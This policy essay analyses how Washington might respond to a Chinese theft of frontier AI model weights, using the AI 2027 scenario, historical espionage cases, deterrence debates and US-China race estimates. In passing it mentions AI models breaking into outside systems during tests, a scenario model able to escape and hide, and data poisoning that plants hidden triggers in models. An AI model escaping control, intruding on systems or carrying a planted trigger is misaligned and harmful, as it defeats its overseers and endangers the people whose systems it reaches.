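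On 29 September 2026 the President and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could examine how a company guards its weights, but a bad result would carry no legal penalty. The accord followed a summer of alarm over the actions of AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, rather than over foreign spies.

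Companies have also tightened their security for other reasons. OpenAI did so in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI accused it of building by distillation. According to Babel, OpenAI moved much of its technology onto computers with no internet connection, put fingerprint locks on some rooms and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them. It had already limited which employees could discuss its new methods, and in 2024 it had put a retired American general, Paul Nakasone, on its board. In summer 2026 Anthropic set out to improve its security after its models had broken into other people's systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of the incidents to a mistake in an outside firm's test environment, which had given the models internet access. Anthropic was still analysing them at the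 end of August.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot R&D for security" against the best-resourced attackers before AI doubles the pace of AI progress. It also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for insider threats. A company that kept to this plan would start working towards SL5 without first having a model stolen. But Anthropic sets the threshold itself and decides whether it has been met.

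The government already has ways to share information. Meserole told Congress that many leading developers have voluntary arrangements with Washington, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. Six companies also exchange warnings about threats to their models through the Frontier Model Forum. He argued for building on these arrangements and for clearer rules on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust law. His organisation speaks for the companies, which would generally prefer voluntary channels to Neuberger's requirements. The Cipher Brief piece goes further and proposes that the President make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for helping protect it, as the Department of Energy does for electricity companies.

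Military ties therefore need only a capable model and a government that wants to use it, but costly security seems to need more. Rosen points out that despite years of warnings, defence money and a series of embarrassing incidents, the industry's two best-known laboratories are still at about SL3. A theft might finally persuade a President to pay for SL4 and SL5 and to make the companies accept the delay. It does in *AI 2027*, but the ten participants in Dean's poll thought an urgent push to SL5 was about half as likely as a slower or smaller response from Washington.

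## Retaliation and military signals

Retaliating against China could provoke a counterattack, unlike imposing new guards and upload limits on an American company that has agreed to them. In *AI 2027* the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent within weeks of the theft, and both governments then move forces around Taiwan. There is no public record of the United States doing either in response to espionage alone. That record is incomplete, because covert operations are meant to stay secret, and officials said that part of the response to SolarWinds would be "unseen".

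### After earlier thefts

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, announced that hackers had taken the files of 4.2 million current and former staff. A month later it said they had also taken the background investigation records of 21.5 million people. These include the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, which would be very useful to a foreign spy agency deciding whom to recruit or blackmail.

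James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect three weeks after the first announcement. He also said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that American agencies would not have hesitated given the same chance. The New York Times reported at the end of July that the Obama administration had decided it must retaliate but could not find a way to do so without causing a wider cyber conflict. One idea was to break through China's internet censorship system. The United States did not publicly retaliate for the breach.

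The administration did prepare sanctions that summer over the theft of business secrets. Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington for urgent talks, and on 25 September Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The pledge did not cover the OPM breach, which was a case of one government spying on another.

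The evidence that the agreement worked is mixed. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and reported in June 2016 that their intrusions had dropped sharply. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By late 2018, a senior National Security Agency official had said publicly that China was well outside its terms.

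On 2 March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese state group was exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Other hackers exploited the same flaws before customers could install the fix, and the British government estimated that more than 250,000 servers were compromised. On 19 July, 139 days after the disclosure, the United States, Britain, the European Union, NATO and several other allies jointly criticised China. Washington blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security and charged four Chinese nationals over a different hacking campaign. It imposed no sanctions on China for the Exchange hack, and the European Union's statement mentioned only activity from Chinese territory.

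The United States has responded just as mildly to thefts of weapons designs. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped hackers choose which files to steal from American defence contractors, including about 630,000 files on the C-17 military transport plane. He went to prison for less than four years, and Washington took no known action against the Chinese air force.

In a more recent case, Nvidia's chief executive stepped down in autumn 2026 after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, whose links to possible chip smuggling American officials were investigating. The matter did not come up when President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A few days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. The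 allegations were unproven and nobody had stolen a model, but the United States responded to suspected Chinese spying close to the centre of American AI with an export rule.

### Copying and breaking

Governments tolerate much spying because they do it themselves. Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency and the CIA, said of the OPM breach that he would have taken the equivalent Chinese files without hesitation, and that the United States should be ashamed of failing to protect its own. A government that treated every theft as an attack would invite others to treat its operations the same way. Dean assumes in his forecasts that the United States has sources inside DeepCent.

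Sabotage does damage that theft does not. OpenBrain still has Agent-2 after the theft, and its researchers lose no working time, but a successful American cyberattack would break DeepCent's machines. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to international law on cyber operations by independent experts, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, though the way a state carries it out might. Most of the experts thought that damaging equipment on another state's territory does violate that state's sovereignty. By the standards governments have applied to each other for decades, the President would be the one escalating.

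The theft of model weights doesn't fall clearly on either side of the line Washington drew in 2015 between commercial theft and ordinary intelligence. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is OpenBrain's trade secret, and China gives it to DeepCent, OpenBrain's main competitor, which the 2015 pledge forbids. But the Pentagon has also hired OpenBrain for cyber work, and DeepCent leads a national project in a guarded state zone, so Beijing could describe the theft as ordinary intelligence against a military supplier. As each company gets closer to its government, it becomes easier to see who ordered the theft but harder to call it a commercial crime.

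### Does one cyberattack lead to another?

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, a 2019 article, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan give four reasons to expect restraint. A government may not have a suitable attack ready when it wants to retaliate, because breaking into a particular network can take months or years. The effects are uncertain and often small. An attack can also reveal the access behind it, which the attacker may have been using to collect intelligence. And because cyberattacks usually do limited harm, victims rarely have cause to respond with bombs or missiles. The argument is theoretical, with examples, and doesn't measure how rare escalation is.

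The President wants results against DeepCent within weeks, but China has cut its network off from the outside. If American hackers have a way in, he must choose between using it to break machines and using it to learn how well DeepCent can run Agent-2. He might reasonably decide that the information is worth more.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested public attitudes in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). They described attacks on the United States to samples of Americans, varying whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means while holding the damage the same. Respondents were much less willing to escalate after a cyberattack, a gap Kreps and Schneider call a firebreak. The public does not decide how to retaliate, but a President who wanted to send ships in response to the theft of model weights would have to persuade Americans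 that it was worth the danger.

For *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled 192 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014, coding each by its purpose, its severity and what the target did next. Only 11 of them, about 6%, produced a political concession. When targets retaliated, they usually did so at a similar or lower level of severity, which counts against the idea that stealing a file leads to war. The low rate of concessions also counts against the President's plan, because it suggests that sabotage would probably not make Beijing give anything up.

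Even if none of the 192 operations had led to an armed clash, a standard statistical rule would put the upper limit on the chance per operation at about 3/192, or 1.6%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to operations like those in the record, which leaves out secret ones and contains no theft of a model that can do research. States have also used force against hackers. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using, but the two sides were already fighting.

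*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as escalating within cyberspace "but not yet out of it". That may change, because AI could weaken some of the restraints on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have kept most known cyber operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 might find in days an entry point that would take human teams a year to find. Washington has also become more open about wanting such tools. Kraprayoon and Ee point out in *When AI runs the operations* that the White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promises to use AI agents for disruption as well as defence.

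Speed may not help the attack on DeepCent's isolated computers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automated attacks are very likely to alert the victim, and that using AI against a specific system for a specific goal may lower the odds of success. The attack on DeepCent is that kind of task, and it fails in the story.

### A different prize

None of the precedents above involved anything like Agent-2. The personnel files stolen in the OPM breach can help a spy agency for years, but they do not make a country's scientists work three times as fast. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AI matching human abilities across the board might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon". A President who believed this about Agent-2 would not use the OPM breach as a guide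 for responding to its theft.

In the case of the atomic bomb, spies did steal something decisive. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, confessed in January 1950 that he had passed its secrets to Moscow. Four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, though the Soviet nuclear test of the previous August had already pushed him that way. The government prosecuted spies and tightened its security, but it did not attack the Soviet programme. An attack would have come too late, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb. In *AI 2027* the Americans discover the theft while DeepCent is still trying to get Agent-2 to run efficiently, when sabotage could still delay that work.

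Sabotage of this sort has more in common with efforts to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons than with retaliation for spying, and states have been much more willing to use force against nuclear programs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The closest case to the scenario is Stuxnet, malicious software that journalists and researchers attribute to the United States and Israel. It reached an Iranian enrichment plant with no internet connection and probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. But it took years to prepare, and Iran soon replaced the machines.

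China was once a target of such planning. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to stop its first nuclear test, including air strikes and sabotage, and sounded out Moscow about acting together. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with then, whereas a President in 2027 would face a country with hundreds of them.

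Even a successful attack on DeepCent might not gain much. Destroying the stolen file would be pointless unless the hackers found every copy, and three terabytes fit on a few hard drives. They would have to stop the computers instead. If an attack idles a share f of DeepCent's computing power for t days, the project loses roughly

delay = f × t

days of work. Disabling half of the chips for three weeks would cost DeepCent about ten days. A longer delay would probably require damage to the power supply, and DeepCent's main site is at the largest nuclear power plant in the world. Chinese officers who saw an intrusion into its control systems would have little reason to assume that the Americans only wanted to slow down a computer.

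### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI far beyond human ability and use it to dominate everyone else. A state that saw such an attempt would disrupt it, and because each state would expect this, none would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

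They want governments to agree on what would count as a dangerous project, set out the steps of a response in advance, and build data centres far from cities. The steps range from spying to physical attack, and the scenario includes something close to most of them.

| Step | In *Superintelligence Strategy* | In *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | States watch each other's AI projects | Chinese spies work inside OpenBrain for years |
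| Covert sabotage | Hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run | The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent |
| Open cyberattack | Attackers disable data centres or their power supply | Does not happen |
| Physical strike | Missiles or bombs hit data centres | The Pentagon draws up a plan in August 2027 |

Under MAIM, the country that is behind has the strongest reason to sabotage its rival, because it fears that the leader will pull away for good, but in *AI 2027* the leader sabotages its rival to stay ahead. Stealing Agent-2 gives China another way to avoid falling far behind, so by MAIM's logic the theft should make a Chinese attack on American data centres less likely. A President who cared mainly about avoiding war might even see some benefit in the theft.

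Critics doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading because nuclear deterrence threatens terrible punishment for an attack that everyone would see, while MAIM would require a government to strike early to stop a project that a rival might not be close to finishing. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that AI progress has no obvious red line and that a sabotaged project might recover quickly. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that spies could miss a breakthrough in methods, because it is less visible than a new building, or could see danger where there was none.

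Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines. Cold War governments were also uncertain about what would provoke the other side. This is a reasonable answer on red lines, but it does less to address the practical problem in the scenario, where the strongest hackers in the world attack a hardened site and achieve almost nothing. The threat of sabotage will not deter much if sabotage is unlikely to work.

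Mueller has since co-written an alternative. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race and keep its options open whatever course AI takes. On that view, the right response to a theft is to make sure the country could withstand whatever China does with the stolen model.

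If investigators privately blamed China within a month, there might be about a one in three chance that a President would order some cyber operation against DeepCent in the next few weeks. Judging only by past American responses to spying, the chance would be far lower, but the history of nuclear programmes and the fact that a covert operation needs no public explanation raise it considerably. An operation that did serious damage is much less likely.

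### When Washington would be the thief

By late 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions of its role-played AI crisis exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who describes their purpose as preparation, not prediction. In Two Moonshots, another exercise that Smith and colleagues ran at RAND, participants in six sessions who thought coming first would give a country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response than those who doubted it. How strongly a President retaliates may therefore depend less on the theft than on what he already believed about AI.

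In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, Americans with policy experience have to respond to an adversary with a powerful AI model. According to a summary of the exercise, they favoured acquiring the model. That could mean several things, but in practice it would probably mean stealing it, because governments rarely sell their best weapons to rivals. The Chinese leadership in *AI 2027* has much the same plan.

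Their preference is not certain evidence of what a real President would do, but it weakens the idea that Washington would regard a weight theft as an outrage that demands punishment. Unlike Clapper and Hayden after the OPM breach, officials may be frightened by the theft, but they may still see it as ordinary espionage if they would order the same operation themselves. RAND's advice to the government has tended to be defensive. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more exercises, more AI expertise in government and stronger critical infrastructure.

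People also respond more slowly when they don't know what a fair response would be. In crisis games about cyberattacks, described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players struggled to define proportionality and responded more tentatively the less sure they were that a government was responsible. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". A proportionate response to stolen weights is even harder to judge, because there are no casualties or broken machines to measure it against.

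### Forces around Taiwan

Moving ships and aircraft is the only public step the President takes in February 2027. The last time Washington made a major show of force near Taiwan during a crisis, in March 1996, it sent two aircraft carrier groups in response to a military threat, after China had fired missiles into the sea near the island. But after a theft of weights, Beijing would see ships arrive with no explanation and would have to guess whether they concerned the model, Taiwan or the cyberattacks.

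Spying has led to a public confrontation when the public could see it. In February 2023, television cameras followed a Chinese surveillance balloon as it drifted across the United States. The Secretary of State postponed a visit to Beijing, and a fighter shot the balloon down. The OPM files were worth far more to Chinese intelligence, but the public could not watch them being stolen. A secret theft of Agent-2, known to a few dozen officials, would put much less pressure on the President to respond publicly.

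Military signals about AI are also dangerous around Taiwan, because TSMC, which makes most of America's AI chips, is there. In *AI 2027*, TSMC still supplies more than 80% of those chips in August 2027, and Chinese hawks urge action against the island for that reason. Beijing could think an American fleet nearby was there to guard the factories, and Washington could mistake Chinese exercises for the start of a blockade that would stop its AI effort.

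CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise that shows how hard such signals can be to interpret. Members of Congress played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in summer 2027, against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent focused on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, then targeted the software and companies that schedule military cargo. It aimed to buy time while American leaders worked out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. The agent had a strategy built into its training, so the exercise is better evidence of what China could do than of what it would choose to do.

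In the war game described in Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, participants also had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or make things worse. American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. Deploying forces over stolen weights would therefore carry the risks of a Taiwan crisis without any sign that one was coming.

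A theft alone seems to have under a 10% chance of leading to visible American military movements within a few weeks. The chance would rise if American sabotage succeeded and China responded openly, or if a crisis over Taiwan was already under way. In a Taiwan crisis, the theft would be one grievance among several, and later accounts might well overstate its role in the confrontation.

### A line to Beijing

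Diplomacy plays almost no part in the scenario's response to the theft. The President sends no demand or warning to Beijing in February, and Chinese overtures about arms control in August produce no result. Real diplomacy had gone further by autumn 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations for the first time. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

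The American and Chinese statements match closely, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and Beijing to artificial intelligence, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither announcement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Both governments would have to require their own companies to report such events, then agree on how serious an event must be before they alert the other side. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

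Earlier talks give some reason for caution. At a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises this mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". In November Trump and Xi also agreed, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans must be involved in major military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements from the talks do not mention this agreement.

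The channel suits accidents, which a government might report to get help or avoid blame, but a government that stole weights would not report the theft. A victim that used the channel to accuse Beijing would get a denial and reveal how much it knew. Bargaining is more promising. The threat of sanctions in 2015 produced a pledge from Beijing within weeks, and Washington has since threatened sanctions against the Chinese company Moonshot over distillation. But China could not convincingly return stolen weights, because it could keep a copy. Washington could bargain over the next theft or over what China does with the model, but it would struggle to check either promise.

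It might be worth warning Beijing about the model itself. OpenBrain's safety team has found that Agent-2 might be able to escape and hide, and DeepCent may not know this when it starts to run the stolen copy. Neither government wants the model loose on the internet. But Beijing could suspect a trick to make it shut down its most useful model, and the warning would confirm that the President knew where Agent-2 was.

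## What a theft does to the race

A lead gives a company time to pause development. If OpenBrain is six months ahead of DeepCent, it can spend three months testing a model it distrusts and still be ahead when it resumes. If it is only two months ahead, the same pause would put it behind. In *AI 2027*, the theft speeds up the race mainly by shrinking OpenBrain's lead, which makes any pause look like a greater competitive risk.

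### The lead from mid-2026 to December 2027

*AI 2027* states DeepCent's distance from OpenBrain at several points. From August 2027 somebody cites it in almost every argument about slowing down.

| Date | DeepCent's distance behind | What people conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months | Beijing plans to steal a model |
| August 2027 | Two months | The White House thinks it must keep going or lose to China |
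| September 2027 | Two months | OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to shelve Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | Two months | Some executives and researchers tell the joint committee that a slowdown would sacrifice the lead |
| November 2027, racing ending | Three months | OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | Diplomats debate a treaty and war, and end up doing nothing |

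In September the safety team asks OpenBrain to replace Agent-4 with Agent-3 until it understands what is wrong. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and pausing alone could give China the lead. Two months later OpenBrain's lead has grown by half, and the leaders treat the growth as a reason to continue. They continue with both the smaller lead and the larger one, so its exact size seems to matter less to them than keeping it.

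The slowdown ending starts from the same evidence and the same two-month lead, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Two members changing sides would turn one ending into the other, so a short lead does not make the race inevitable in the story. OpenBrain loses its lead because it spends October training a less capable model, and by December, according to *AI 2027*, its AIs and DeepCent's have similar ability. The President makes up for this by merging the leading American projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

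Counting the lead in calendar months hides how far apart the two companies are. The research progress multiplier allows another measure. Call the progress that a company's researchers would make in a month without AI a month of ordinary progress. Then

distance = months behind × average multiplier over those months

In mid-2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is roughly 1.5, so a six-month lead is worth about nine months of ordinary progress. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, averaging about 17.5, so a two-month lead is worth about 35 months of ordinary progress. The lead has shrunk by two-thirds in calendar time but nearly quadrupled in research progress.

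The 35 months are the relevant figure for a defence official worried about what OpenBrain's AI can do that DeepCent's cannot. Dividing them by DeepCent's pace gives the time OpenBrain could stop before losing its lead. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, so that time is about three and a half months. DeepCent's shortage of chips would lengthen it, and improvements in its own AI would shorten it. The slowdown ending, in which the lead disappears in about two months, is at the short end of what one would expect from these numbers.

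### What the copy is worth each month

Agent-2, the best model DeepCent could steal, triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on better methods. A month after the theft, Agent-3 raises it to four times the ordinary pace. Even if DeepCent used its stolen copy as well as OpenBrain used the original, it would fall further behind, making three months of ordinary progress every month while OpenBrain made four.

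DeepCent also has half as much computing power as OpenBrain at the time of the theft, according to a note in *AI 2027*, and this is the main reason it progresses about half as fast in August. If research slows in proportion to computing power, Agent-2 gives DeepCent one and a half months of progress each month instead of three.

Stolen algorithmic secrets add directly to DeepCent's progress, because it does not have to discover those methods itself. In March 2027, OpenBrain makes four months of progress a month, so if spies pass on a quarter of its new methods, DeepCent's total rises by one month of progress. The table compares these cases for that month. For the cases without a theft, it assumes that DeepCent's own model is about as good as the early Agent-1, with a multiplier of 1.5.

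| DeepCent's position | Its progress in a month | Ground it loses in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, half the chips | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Stolen Agent-2, half the chips | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Own model, half the chips, a quarter of OpenBrain's new methods | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Stolen Agent-2, half the chips, a quarter of the new methods | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Stolen Agent-2, as many chips as OpenBrain | 3 | 1 |

On these assumptions, a steady leak of a quarter of OpenBrain's methods helps DeepCent more each month than the stolen model does. With the model and half as many chips, DeepCent would need about 63% of OpenBrain's new methods to keep pace. These estimates slightly overstate the benefit of spying, because DeepCent would have found some of the methods itself and may lack the chips to use others.

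The table leaves out the theft's biggest benefit because it comes all at once. Once DeepCent has Agent-2 running, it goes from about six months behind to nearly level, then slips to two months behind by August. The gap is also that small because China's last spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, and because Beijing has put most of the country's AI chips into one project. *AI 2027* does not estimate how far behind DeepCent would have been without the theft, so we can't tell how much of the four-month reduction in the gap the theft caused.

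Two other parts of the story make the monthly loss less serious. First, better methods account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from adding computing power, which AI researchers do not speed up much. The scenario therefore treats a fourfold gain in research as roughly a doubling of overall progress. If the other half continues at its normal rate, overall progress is (m + 1) / 2, where m is the research multiplier. That gives 2.5 for OpenBrain and 2 for a rival making full use of Agent-2, so the monthly loss is half a month instead of one. Second, a follower can catch up quickly when the leader has few discoveries left to make. By September OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week and will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's basic design.

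### Is China running the same race?

All of this assumes that Beijing wants the most capable AI in the world and would use its chips for AI research to get it. Lohn told the congressional commission in April 2026 that China appears to be in a different race. American companies want to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, in the hope that AI will eventually improve itself. Chinese companies mostly compete for wide adoption, with free models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many uses. He warned against assuming that Beijing shares the American fixation on having the most capable systems.

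Some of Beijing's choices support him. Its censorship system blocks American AI services. Washington loosened its controls on some AI chips in late 2025, but the Commerce Secretary told the Senate the following April that China had not bought any of them. Lohn attributes this to a policy of building up Chinese chipmakers even if it means shortages. A government that expected superhuman AI within a year or two would probably have bought the chips.

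Beijing might not trust a stolen model either. Lohn notes that Chinese authorities worry about foreign AI carrying its makers' views or hidden triggers, and he cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger. DeepCent would have to consider whether OpenBrain had planted something in Agent-2 before letting it write the code for DeepCent's next model. Checking would use up some of the time the theft had gained.

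*AI 2027* anticipates part of this objection, because in the scenario China's General Secretary commits to AI only in mid-2026. Lohn's account of China fits the period before then, so he disagrees with the scenario less about what Beijing has wanted than about how soon that will change.

Lohn calls China's incentives to steal mixed but growing. The best models now help hackers, and Anthropic had kept Mythos off the open market, so Beijing could find out what it could do only by stealing it. American companies also hold long lists of unfixed software flaws. A thief who wants these things does not need many chips or a plan to build superhuman AI, and the theft could do serious harm without changing the race much.

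### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap in months agree fairly well. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. In the same month, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) gave about seven months, citing the research group Epoch AI. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk, says the best Chinese models score what American ones scored six and a half months earlier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

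Estimates in percentages make the gap sound much smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the shortfall in performance at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in a state-owned newspaper, had it at about 3%. Both kinds of estimate can be right, because

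percentage gap = months behind × monthly rise in scores

If the best scores rise by half a percent a month, a six-month delay looks like a gap of 3%. As the best models approach full marks, their scores bunch together and the gap shrinks, even if the delay stays the same. The delay in months is therefore more useful for deciding how long the United States could pause.

The real gap in 2026 is therefore close to the six months that *AI 2027* forecast for the middle of the year. But China has fewer chips than the story gives it. In *AI 2027*, American companies hold about 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China holds 10%, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the real ratio at roughly sixteen to one. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If DeepCent had a quarter of OpenBrain's chips instead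 of half, Agent-2 would give it only 0.75 months of progress per month, no more than its own weaker model gives it in the story.

China also benefits a good deal from American research without stealing any weights. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. They do this by training on American models' answers, copying methods that have already worked and picking up ideas at parties, though the article also lists stolen weights. By these estimates, following closely already saves them about seven months. Stealing the best American model could at most close the remaining six or seven months, and only until the Americans built the next one.

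Most of these estimates compare released models. An American company's best internal model may be well ahead of anything it sells, and out of reach of distillation. ChinaTalk therefore expects longer delays before release, to preserve the American lead. Those delays would also leave theft as one of the few ways to get the newest models, which is China's position when it steals Agent-2.

### Would Washington race harder?

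One lesson *AI 2027* draws from its story is that the United States presses on despite warning signs because China is only a few months behind. Anthropic expects companies in a neck-and-neck race to release models without sensible testing and governments to put off regulation, whereas a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave time for both testing and regulation. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, described the United States as "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that "every month counts". An official who thinks this way will want to hurry after learning that a theft by China has just cut the lead by several months.

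Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* makes the best case against the idea that a theft would destroy American willingness to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that any slowdown in democracies "will be limited by the lead" over China. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and got no clear answer. Chinese models had trailed on benchmarks all year, yet people still talked as if China were catching up. If no lead is ever large enough, the US was never willing to slow down, and losing part of its lead to a theft would not change that. In the November scene of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is three months ahead and still racing, which fits her argument.

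But Qian also argues that perceived threats shape these decisions more than benchmark scores do. If the President's advisers described a theft to him as a disaster, it would be a vivid threat regardless of its effect on the measured gap. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that a six-month lead would produce caution, but a weaker reason to think that a theft would change nothing.

ChinaTalk suggests that if Chinese companies depend on learning from American models, they will slow down when the Americans do, so the United States could regulate its own companies without losing its lead. A stolen model that can do research weakens this argument, because DeepCent could keep improving Agent-2 while OpenBrain paused, though having few chips would slow its progress.

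#### A race that needs no thief

The opposite view is that a theft would add little to the race because the American companies are already racing each other. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals are much closer behind it than DeepCent is, so if OpenBrain paused, it would lose its lead to one of them long before the United States lost its lead over China.

Much of what happened in 2026 supports this, and no publicly known theft of an American frontier model prompted any of it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or about 2% of national output. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals or outside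 institutions to restrain everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Later that month, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

There may have been thefts that the public does not know about. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, repeats a claim by the company Gladstone AI that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. If the insiders are right, the thefts have not let Chinese companies catch up, since their published models have stayed six or seven months behind. Perhaps the copies were less useful to Chinese developers than *AI 2027* assumes, or the thieves kept them for hacking. The insiders may also have been repeating rumours.

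The race can't be treated as purely commercial, because the companies' own remedy for it depends on government. One rule for every American company could end their contest, but it would not bind DeepCent, so a theft would damage that proposal most. Washington was not close to adopting such a rule in the autumn of 2026, so a theft then would probably have changed what officials said about China more than how fast anyone worked. But a theft could easily change the mind of a President who was already inclined to slow the companies down.

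#### Arming the rival

A theft could also be an argument against racing, because a country that cannot protect its models develops them partly for its rival. Gladstone AI's report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the United States cannot keep a lasting advantage until it fixes severe security problems, whether or not it starts a national project. Mahmood goes further, saying the hundreds of billions of dollars going into American AI are probably helping to fuel Beijing's ambitions. Lohn wants Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them energy, water, finance or relief from regulation.

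None of them concludes that the United States should slow down. Mahmood wants better-staffed government offices to help it win, and Lohn asks for a condition on public support. But their reasoning leads some way towards slowing. Suppose an advance would add A months to the American lead, a rival steals it with probability p, and the rival can use a share u of its benefit. The expected gain in the lead is

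A × (1 − p × u)

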